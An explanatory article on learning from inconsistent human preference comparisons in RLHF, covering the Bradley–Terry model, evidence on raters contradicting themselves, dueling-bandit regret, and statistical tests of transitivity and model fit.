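# Learning from inconsistent human preference comparisons without a model of the raters' errors

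## Comparisons, rater models and what a guarantee promises

Learning from comparisons is a part of machine learning in which people, called raters, repeatedly pick the better of two options, and an algorithm infers from their picks which options people value. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a mathematical model of such choices in 1927, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most widely used one in 1952. The best-known application today is training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where the two options are responses to the same prompt. Raters disagree with one another and sometimes contradict themselves. The usual algorithms assume a formula for how raters make mistakes. That formula is hard to check, so some researchers have worked out what can be guaranteed about an algorithm without it.

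### Why developers collect comparisons

Nobody can write an equation for a helpful answer, so the training signal has to come from people. Raters can compare two answers without a fixed scale. If they instead score each answer, say from 1 to 5, one rater's 4 can be another's 3, and the same rater may grow stricter over an afternoon. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) also points out that judging is much easier than writing, since most people can tell a good answer from a bad one even if they couldn't write the good one.

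Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparing against scoring with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A hundred people did each task, randomly assigned either to type in numbers or only to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons so that they could measure errors the same way for both groups. Direct comparison had the lower error rate on all seven tasks. For distances between cities, people who compared got the order wrong 17% of the time and took a median of 84 seconds, while people who typed numbers got it wrong 46% of the time and took a median of 305 seconds. The gap was smaller for counting spelling mistakes (40% for comparison, 46% for numbers) and for rating product taglines (29% and 31%), where no true answer exists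 and "error" only means disagreement. Two numbers already determine a comparison, so these results suggest that people do not compare items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting.

A comparison yields only one bit of information. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons beat scores only when the noise in the comparisons is low enough, which a developer can test on a few items with known answers. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) identifies a realistic setting in which a mix of scores and comparisons beats either one alone for the same budget. Developers still mostly train on comparisons. According to Lambert, some early projects let raters mark how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but then kept only which response they preferred.

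Developers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version for statisticians. Developers first fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and raters compare them. From these picks the developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. This last step uses the reward model in place of the raters, so a mistake in converting picks into scores directly affects the language model's training.

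### From picks to scores

The conversion starts from the preference probability p(i, j), the chance that a rater picks response i over response j. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines it as the share of all comparisons between these two responses to the same prompt that i won. This definition uses no scores and no model of the rater.

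Scores enter with the link function, a formula that turns the difference between two options' values into a preference probability. In the Bradley–Terry model every option i has a score r(i), and the link function is the logistic curve:

$$p(i,j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(i) - r(j))}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being picked. If one answer scores 1 higher, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1 and 0 predict the same picks as scores of 101 and 100. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. To train a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the raters' picks most probable. Each pick adds a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner was ahead by 1 and 1.31 if the loser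 was.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lays out one derivation of the logistic curve, in which the rater perceives each option's value with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic curve. Thurstone used Gaussian errors and got a slightly different curve. Part of the logistic curve's appeal is that it makes the calculus easy.

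In this literature, a "rational" rater has a stable score for each option and picks the higher-scoring option more often the larger the gap between the scores. Many papers multiply this gap by a rationality parameter, β. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random. With a gap of 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies this rule as the one that assumes the least about the rater. If all we know is how far a rater's choices fall short of the best choice on average, this rule has the highest entropy of all the patterns of choice that fit.

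The definition doesn't require the scores to track quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some raters favour longer answers or reward confidence in wrong ones. A rater who did so with perfect consistency would count as rational. The definition excludes raters whose picks no fixed set of scores can explain, because the picks are circular or change with mood and wording. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common abstraction as one that gives each pair a fixed preference probability and treats disagreement as noise around it.

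Critics think that real raters routinely depart from this model. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback depends on the person and the setting and changes over time. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that a single β treats every error as random, whereas cognitive biases push many people the same way on the same question. Adding raters averages out random errors but not these shared biases. They propose a separate β for each comparison, set lower where a language model flags a likely bias, but they still assume that a true score exists.

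### Three responses that no scores can fit

In an invented example with one prompt and three responses, X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% of the time, and Z beats X 60% of the time.

No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because X would have to score above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. The odds are 9 to 1 for X over Y and 3 to 2 for Y over Z, so the model predicts that X beats Z at 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time, but X beats Z only 40% of the time.

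Raters can produce a majority cycle even when each of them is consistent. If three equal groups rank the responses X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The cycle here is too strong to come from such disagreement alone. Anyone with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority verdicts, so if every rater had one, the three percentages could add up to at most 200. They add up to 210, so if the same pool answers all three questions, at least one rater in ten must contradict themselves.

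### How much a learner assumes

The learner is the algorithm that chooses comparisons and draws conclusions from them. The table lists the assumptions it may make about raters, from strongest to weakest. The last column gives a pattern that each assumption rules out but the next one allows.

| Assumption | What it takes for granted | A pattern it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | Every option has a score, and the link function is the logistic curve | A beats B 73%, B beats C 73%, A beats C 96% |
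| Unknown link function | Every option has a score, and some increasing curve turns gaps into probabilities | A beats B 90%, B beats C 60%, A beats C 55% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time | X, Y and Z above |
| Fixed but arbitrary probabilities | Each pair has its own probability, which never changes | X beats Y 90% in one week and 40% in the next |
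| Probabilities that change at will | Nothing | None |

A straight-line link function predicts the 96% in the top row from two steps of 73%. The logistic curve predicts 88% and Thurstone's Gaussian curve 89%, so a developer would need very many comparisons to tell those two apart. Some analyses lose little by dropping the logistic curve. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) requires only a smooth, symmetric link function that does not steepen as the gap grows.

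Weak stochastic transitivity assumes only that the options can be ordered, not that they have scores. If there are no ties, one option beats every other and is called the Condorcet winner. Several algorithms make the even weaker assumption that a Condorcet winner exists, so the other options may form cycles. X, Y and Z have no Condorcet winner.

If the probabilities can be arbitrary, the learner can't infer one pair's probability from another's. A hundred options then have 4,950 separate probabilities, compared with 99 independent score gaps under the Bradley–Terry model. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) covers the setting with the weakest assumptions, in which an imaginary adversary sets all the probabilities afresh in every round. Assuming an adversary is useful because a guarantee that holds against it also holds when raters get tired, tastes change or a new team of raters takes over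 halfway through.

### Dueling bandits and regret

Most of these guarantees concern a problem called the dueling bandit, which Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2009. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler must divide the time between trying different slot machines and playing the one that has paid best so far. In the dueling version, the learner has K options and T rounds. Each round, it shows a rater two options and sees only which one the rater prefers, not by how much.

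The usual measure of success is regret, the total loss from not having shown the best option every time. Let b be the best option, and let i and j be the two options shown in round t. Then

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \big(p(b, i_t) - \tfrac12\big) + \big(p(b, j_t) - \tfrac12\big) \Big]$$

If the best option beats the two options shown 60% and 70% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The regret is zero if the learner compares the best option with itself, and it is never more than 1 per round. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) halves the sum, which leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

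Theorists state how regret grows with T and usually omit constants and the effect of K. For T = 1,000,000, the three most important rates compare as follows.

| Growth of regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 |

With regret of order √T or T^(2/3), the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner is learning, though after a million rounds the average is ten times higher in the second case. With regret of order T, the average never shrinks, so a guarantee of that size is empty. Stronger assumptions can give far better rates. Under strict regularity conditions, interleaved filtering, an early algorithm, has regret of order (K/Δ) log T, where K is the number of options and Δ is the best option's lead over its closest rival. With ten options and a million rounds, that is about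 1,400 for a lead of 0.1, but about 140,000 for a lead of 0.001, which is far worse than √T.

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can stop and name the best option with at most a chosen chance of error. Every comparison counts equally. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such counts, estimating a preference probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 comparisons, while estimating it to within 0.4 takes 12. Regret instead depends on which options the learner showed, so comparing two poor options adds a lot of regret even if the answer is informative.

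The right measure depends on who sees the options. A company that buys comparisons in batches from paid raters loses nothing when a rater reads two bad answers, so it cares about the number of comparisons. A chatbot that shows two answers to a live user is closer to the regret setting. A bound on the number of comparisons also gives a bound on regret. If a learner can find the best option in N comparisons with a 1/T chance of error, and then shows that option against itself for the rest of the T rounds, its expected regret is at most about N + 1. The converse does not hold, because a learner with low regret mostly shows good options and may never find out how the poor ones rank.

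The formula for regret needs a best option, and X, Y and Z don't have one. If regret is measured against X, a learner that shows Z against itself in every round has a regret of −0.2 per round, because Z beats X. That is lower than a perfect learner's regret, which should be zero. If regret is measured against Y, a learner that shows X against itself in every round has a regret of −0.8 per round.

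A guarantee for learning from inconsistent raters therefore depends on the assumptions made about their errors. One approach is to assume how raters err, as the Bradley–Terry model does. The guarantee is then about their true preferences, but it holds only if the model is correct. A second approach is to assume only a limit on how much they err. A corruption budget C caps the total departure from an ideal rater over all T rounds, without restricting the pattern of errors. A third approach is to assume neither and change the goal, for instance to finding the option with the best average record against the others (its Borda score). X, Y and Z have such an option even though each of them loses to another. This goal can always be met, but the developer has to decide whether it is the one they wanted.

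## How often raters contradict themselves

Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters sometimes contradict themselves. If a rater picks one response 80% of the time, and each pick is independent of the last, the chance of the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For two equally good responses it is 0.5. A changed answer is therefore not evidence against the model, but a pattern in the changes would be, for instance if raters change their answer whenever the wording changes, or switch more often in one direction than the other. Detecting such a pattern requires asking the same person about the same material more than once, which developers rarely do.

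### Repeating a comparison

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. People rated each pair on a five-step scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68.0%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9%) where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better.

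The overall rate matches what the 80% rater above would produce, so random noise alone could explain it. Some of the changes were also mild, because a move to "about the same" counted as a change. The sample is too small to show much about whether strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. Even if both were equally stable, a gap this large would turn up about one time in six. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences and kept only the 291 strong ones from the 673 comparisons in which people had preferred one answer. That is a lot of data to discard based on 29 repeats. Close calls are useful under the Bradley–Terry model because they show which answers have nearly equal scores.

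In other recent studies that repeated comparisons, raters' consistency ranged from close to random to very high. In *PriorProof* (2026), which concerns the novelty of mathematical proofs, one human rater saw 12 pairs three times each and gave the same answer all three times on only 4 of them. Random answers would match all three times on 3 pairs, on average. The rater spent a median of about seven seconds on material that takes 90 to 120 seconds to read. AI judges were fully consistent on 9 to 11 of the 12 pairs. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then later rated the same pairs in reverse order. The paper reports that each person's ratings were highly stable. But they were judging similarity, which is closer to a question of fact than preference is.

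Raters can also look inconsistent without contradicting themselves. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had 30 people compare summaries by the same two language models, with five different pairs of summaries for each text. On news articles, raters favoured the same model in all five pairs only 46% of the time. But each pair contained different summaries, so a rater who switched models may have been right both times. Raters were more consistent when the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart.

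### Scoring the same thing twice

More repeats exist for ratings, where people score one item at a time instead of choosing between two. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public data sets for them in *Position*, a paper arguing that much human feedback does not reflect real preferences. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both scales run to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

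By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same response, and in the other 71 the rater was scoring different text. In an appendix analysis of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. In about 106 of the 240 pairs counted as inconsistent, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score, and Ghafouri and colleagues count these as consistent in their closer analysis.

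The clearest cases are 44 exact repeats in PRISM, where a rater scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, the rater had no real opinion. In 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

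These 44 cases can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. The classification is also a judgment about what someone was thinking. The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as "no real opinion", but this result was nearly guaranteed because they used the type of content to decide the category.

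The reworded prompts are better evidence. Three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words, which gave 281 pairs of scores, each from a single rater. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these pairs and more than 30 apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a near-identical request with different technical terms. On the four pairs where one prompt was worse, raters got the order wrong by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 judgments. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. The team's own survey on wording had only 15 participants.

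### Errors that lean in one direction

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm scores on average, which would not happen if raters' errors were random. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Treating every rater alike therefore makes the average more lenient.

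They then simulated a developer with a small budget by drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Removing the unsteady raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix gives counts: 17 prompts changed label when only the steadier half voted, and 11 when only the less steady half did. It does not connect these counts to the percentage. With five voters, some labels would flip by chance alone.

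A more basic problem is that the measure compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, so a rater who carefully separates mild privacy questions from severe ones also counts as unsteady. Steady raters may not be more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering by these measures improves a reward model.

The leniency may matter less for comparisons. Someone who scores everything 13 points lower than other people still picks the same response from any pair, because only the gap between the two scores counts. A bias distorts comparisons when it favours one kind of response. This could happen here if lenient raters mind risky answers less and so choose them over cautious ones more often, but we can't tell from the PluriHarms scores whether they do.

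### Cycles

A researcher can also look for contradictions without repeating any question, by checking whether one person's choices form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes this as a measure of self-consistency, provided the person applies one fixed criterion, such as grammar. With a broad criterion like overall quality, someone can produce a cycle without making a mistake. The test is also weak because a person who flips a coin for each of three pairs produces a cycle only one time in four. It takes many repeated comparisons to tell whether a cycle reflects the person's actual preferences or chance.

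Human cycle rates for language-model outputs are hard to find. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, but it reports a cycle test only for AI judges. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Most of the human data can't be used to measure individual cycle rates because it comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where different people vote on different answers. Pooled votes can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is consistent, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows.

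The nearest human evidence comes from *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026). Five evaluators each compared 170 pairs of texts per claim, drawn from 130 texts arguing against that claim. The researchers ranked the texts by wins minus losses in each evaluator's own choices, and 83% to 89% of that evaluator's choices agreed with the ranking. This agreement is weak evidence of consistency because each text appeared in fewer than three of an evaluator's comparisons on average, so the ranking mostly repeats the choices it is checked against. By a rough calculation, random choices would agree with a ranking built from them about 81% of the time.

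Work on AI judges at least suggests where to look for cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that GPT-4 Turbo generally produced more cycles when the models it compared were closer in quality. *ELSPR* (2025) gives two explanations, both with parallels in people. Some differences are too small to notice, as with neighbouring shades between yellow and orange, and sometimes the criteria conflict. If "better" means better on two out of three qualities, three responses can form a cycle even when the judge assesses every quality correctly.

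### Which errors average out

Developers usually deal with noisy labels by collecting more of them. How well that works depends on where the inconsistency comes from.

| Source of inconsistency | If the same rater answers again | If the developer collects more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The answer sometimes flips, in no particular direction | The slips cancel |
| No real opinion | The answer is close to a coin flip, unless some cue such as length decides it | Coin flips cancel, but a shared cue does not |
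| A preference built on the spot | The answer depends on wording, order or what the rater has just read | The errors cancel only if those conditions vary between raters |
| A different reading of the question | The answer stays the same | The result settles on a mix of readings that depends on who does the rating |

Random slips are easier to handle than a consistent lean. If every answer has a 10% chance of flipping, a response that should win 70% of the time still wins 66%. Sampling error shrinks with more labels, from about 10 percentage points either way with 100 labels to about 1 point with 10,000. More labels do not reduce a lean. Suppose 52% of raters would favour a response on reflection, but its plain formatting lowers its share by 5 points. It then wins 47% of the time, and 10,000 labels only make the developer confident in the wrong answer. A lean like this also makes the total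 error C grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Both outcomes appear in PluriHarms. Between two wordings of a request about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes mostly cancelled, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor requests, a similar share of raters (24.2%) changed their score by that much, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Asking more people would not close that gap, because one wording alarmed people more than the other.

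It is hard to tell whether raters hold a view at all. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each make 20 comparisons of AI responses. After four of the 20, the next page presented the rejected response as the one the person had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. This suggests that many people did not hold their choices firmly enough to defend them, or weren't paying much attention. It doesn't show that anyone chose wrongly, because the swaps came after the choices. Some of the justifications described the response the person had really picked.

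Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong, by training reward models on 160,800 human comparisons with some of the labels swapped. Swapping a random 30% made the smaller of two models reverse its ranking on about 20% of test pairs, compared with the same model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% with the narrowest margins made it reverse 40%. People are also least sure of their answers on close calls. When Wu swapped a random half of the labels, which leaves no information in them, the model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the response. So meaningless labels may cancel out in a simple count of votes, but a model trained on them can still end up with a preference that no rater expressed.

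Inconsistency is hardest to spot when raters interpret a criterion differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer the same way every time, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. Collecting more labels gives a stable result, but that result changes if the developer hires a different mix of raters.

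### Whether a richer noise model would help

Many statistical models are more flexible than Bradley–Terry. Some give each rater their own parameters, and others add an effect for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that such models could absorb any pattern of inconsistency, which they call the strongest version of the standard view. They accept that these models exist but argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a response with no opinion behind it, but could still learn from one that depends on the wording, provided the wording stays fixed. A single noise model for both would blur that difference. They add that a standard noise model is worst at handling errors that lean towards leniency.

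The point about leniency is weaker, because a model could include a leniency parameter for each rater. The stronger argument is that the data may not reveal the raters' errors. A single pick looks the same whether the rater held a view, made one up or clicked at random. Parameters for each rater can show who disagrees with everyone else, but they can't distinguish a cue that sways everyone from a shared preference. The separate β that Horter and colleagues proposed for each comparison has a similar limit, because lowering β moves a preference probability towards 50% and never past it.

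Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, which is evidence against the view that the raters were simply careless and that better screening would fix the problem. They also tried to predict who would be inconsistent from age, education, politics and other traits, and found almost no relationship, so a developer can't easily screen people in advance.

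Collecting the missing data need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would reveal people who answer at random, but finding people who respond to the wording also requires reworded items. To learn whether two raters understand "helpful" differently, researchers would need to interview them or compare how different groups answer the same items.

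## Why raters' answers cannot prove them rational

Repeating a question shows whether one rater's answers are stable, but not whether a whole pool's answers fit the Bradley–Terry model. Whether the pool's answers can reveal a departure from the model depends on which comparisons the developer collected, because some data sets fit it however erratically the raters behaved. Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores reflect what the raters value.

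### Data that cannot contradict the model

Pukdee and colleagues state exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits. Each response i must have a positive number h(i) such that, for every pair that raters compared, the odds of one response over the other equal the ratio of their numbers:

$$\frac{p(i,j)}{p(j,i)} = \frac{h(i)}{h(j)}$$

These numbers are the scores in another form, since h(i) is e raised to the power r(i).

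Suppose a prompt has two responses and raters pick the first 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the numbers 4 and 1 meet the condition. Any other split can be matched the same way, provided each response wins sometimes. If raters judged the pair only once, the losing response has no wins, but the developer can still fit the result as closely as they like by making the winner's number larger.

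Pukdee and colleagues describe the typical data set as a list of prompts, each with a winning and a losing response. If each prompt has only one pair, neither response appears in any other comparison, so the developer can score each pair separately and always put the winner above the loser. This works whether the raters' preferences were stable, circular or nonexistent. In practice a reward model has to compute every score from the text, so it may fit badly. But a bad fit would show a limit of the network or of what the text reveals, not that the responses have no scores.

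Adding more responses does not help if the comparisons only form a chain. If raters compare W with X, X with Y, and Y with Z, the developer can set W's number to 1 and then choose numbers for X, Y and Z in turn to match the answers. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) shows that whenever the comparisons contain no loop, numbers can be found to fit any possible pattern of answers, so there is nothing to test.

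A loop of comparisons creates a condition that the answers can violate. The three ratios around the loop X, Y and Z multiply to 1, so the three odds must too. In the cycle from the first section, the odds multiply to 9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 20. If raters compare every pair of K responses, there are (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent conditions, which is 1 for three responses, 3 for four and 4,851 for a hundred.

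Pukdee and colleagues also identify an indirect warning sign in how the developer produced the pairs. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two sources, the Bradley–Terry model fits automatically, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. The model is more doubtful if the developer made each winner by editing its loser, because this links the two responses. Such a link doesn't prove the model wrong, since scores can still fit the preference probabilities of linked pairs. Testing for a link is hard with long texts, though standard independence tests work on simpler data.

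### Failing to find a cycle and ruling one out

If the data contain loops, a developer can test for cycles. Researchers have usually assumed weak stochastic transitivity and looked for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026) argues in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that finding too little evidence against transitivity does not confirm it.

Suppose raters compare each pair among X, Y and Z four times, and X beats Y 4–0, Y beats Z 4–0 and Z beats X 4–0. Raters with transitive preferences could still produce this result. If they always pick X over Y and Y over Z, and pick X over Z 51% of the time, they would produce it almost 6% of the time (0.49⁴), so a developer could not reject transitivity at the usual 5% level. Since no result could look more circular, a sensible test with only four comparisons per pair would never reject transitivity for any group of raters.

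Reports that most triples are transitive have a similar weakness. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) collected online workers' comparisons of documents for search queries. When the workers had to name a winner, their pooled judgments were transitive in 96% of triples. The other 4% may be real cycles or the result of chance, and chance may also have hidden some real cycles. When workers could declare a tie, the share of transitive triples fell to 75%. If document A tied with B and B tied with C, A tied with C in only 32% of cases. One likely reason is that two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

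Toyoda reverses the burden of proof. The starting assumption is that transitivity fails, and the data must show otherwise. For three responses the test works as follows. Raters compare each pair n times, and w is the share of those comparisons that one response of the pair won. The evidence that this pair is not an even split is

$$D = 2n\,\big[\,w\ln(2w) + (1-w)\ln(2(1-w))\,\big]$$

which is zero at w = ½ and grows as w moves away from it. Three responses can form a cycle in only two ways: X over Y over Z over X, or the reverse. For each cycle, Toyoda adds up D for the pairs whose results went against it. The test statistic is the smaller of the two sums, because the data must rule out both cycles. If it exceeds 4.23, the developer can conclude at the 5% level that preferences are transitive.

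The threshold is 4.23 because, with many comparisons, the statistic exceeds that value only 5% of the time in the hardest case to judge. In that case, two pairs are exactly even and raters always answer the third the same way, against the order that the ties allow. Toyoda proves that the same threshold works for any number of options if the statistic is the smallest value over all triples.

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each in 55% of comparisons. Only the X–Z result goes against the cycle X over Y over Z over X, and it contributes 0.0100 × n. Two results go against the reverse cycle, so they contribute twice as much. The statistic is the smaller of these amounts, 0.0100 × n, which reaches 4.23 at about 420 comparisons per pair. If all three rates are 60%, each comparison contributes four times as much, so about 105 per pair are enough. The table extends this to ten responses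 (45 pairs), assuming every observed rate is the same.

| Observed win rate in every pair | Comparisons needed per pair | Total for ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 2,640 | about 119,000 |
| 55% | about 420 | about 19,000 |
| 60% | about 105 | about 4,700 |
| 70% | about 26 | about 1,200 |

These figures are for the observed rates. If the true rate is 55%, the observed rates will vary around it, and three responses would pass the test roughly 40% of the time with 420 comparisons per pair and about 80% of the time with 900. Toyoda's simulations covered 3, 10 and 15 options, 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, and true win rates of 55%, 60% and 65%. The test generally succeeded more often as the number of comparisons and the win rate rose. When the true preferences contained a cycle with 60% win rates, the test did not classify them as transitive in any of 2,000 runs.

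Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, designed an earlier test for dueling bandits. It combines a separate test for each pair, and it can either choose the comparisons itself or work with those it is given. When it chooses, it needs close to the smallest possible number of comparisons. But its guarantee holds only if every preference probability differs from 50% by at least a margin fixed in advance. In Toyoda's simulations with two exactly even pairs, its rate of false confirmations rose well above 5% as the data grew. Ties are a realistic worry for language models, since two samples from the same model are often about equally good. The earlier test generally did better than Toyoda's when all the true rates were 55%, but it needed more data to reach high power when they were 65%.

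A positive result from either test shows only that the options have an order, not that any scores can reproduce the preference probabilities.

### Testing the Bradley–Terry model with many options

Checking the Bradley–Terry model can take far fewer comparisons per pair than ruling out every cycle. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, start from the assumption that the model holds and look for evidence against it. They measure departure from the model, roughly, as the typical gap (the root mean square) between the true preference probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With K options and n comparisons of every pair, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect is of order

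$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{K n}}$$

Two comparisons per pair give 0.07 for 100 options and 0.007 for 10,000, up to a constant factor. Each pair carries little information, but the number of pairs grows with the square of K, while the number of scores grows only with K. As K increases, the loops therefore place more conditions on the answers, and small violations of many conditions add up.

Their test estimates the scores and adds up the squared mismatches between scores and answers, after subtracting what sampling noise would produce. It needs at least two comparisons per pair, because a single answer gives no idea of the noise. The guarantee has other conditions:

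- No preference probability is too close to 0 or 1.
- Every option appears in a similar number of pairs.
- The comparisons connect the options well, with no group joined to the rest by only a few pairs.

Raters can compare a random selection of pairs instead of every pair, as long as each of the K options is compared with somewhat more than log K others. The total number of comparisons then grows like nK log K. Judging each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 options twice would take 9,900 judgments, all on responses to one prompt. A developer who spreads 9,900 judgments over 9,900 prompts learns nothing about the model's fit. The test also can't check pairs that raters never saw.

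Makur and Singh's test starts by assuming the model, so passing it does not confirm the model. A pass suggests that the typical gap is below the threshold, but the model can still fail badly on a few pairs. If three of the 4,950 pairs form a cycle and are each 30 percentage points away from the model, the typical gap is about 0.7 points, a tenth of the threshold for two comparisons per pair. Gaps near the threshold can also matter, because Makur and Singh prove that a departure of order 1/√K can be enough for Bradley–Terry scores and Borda scores to rank two options in opposite orders.

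Testing becomes much harder when raters choose the best of several responses. The Bradley–Terry model extends to this case by assuming a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If raters pick X three times as often as Y when shown only those two, they should still pick X three times as often as Y when Z is added. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of choices needed to test this grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined size of all the sets that raters choose from. If those are all the possible sets drawn from 20 options, the square root is about 3,200, and for 40 options it is about 4.7 million. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and how far the choices depart from the principle. The number is so large because choices can break the principle in far more ways than they can obey it, and a general test has to detect every kind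 of violation.

If the developer cares only about pairs, Seshadri and Ugander's bound grows only in proportion to the number of options, which agrees with Makur and Singh's result. Seshadri and Ugander prove limits but do not supply a test. They report that the older tests economists use performed badly in simulations. One study found that these tests often rejected data generated by the model itself, even with very large samples, and often passed data from other models.

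### What the tests take for granted

The tests of transitivity and of the Bradley–Terry model drop one assumption about raters, but they all still assume that each answer is independent of the others and that each pair has a fixed preference probability.

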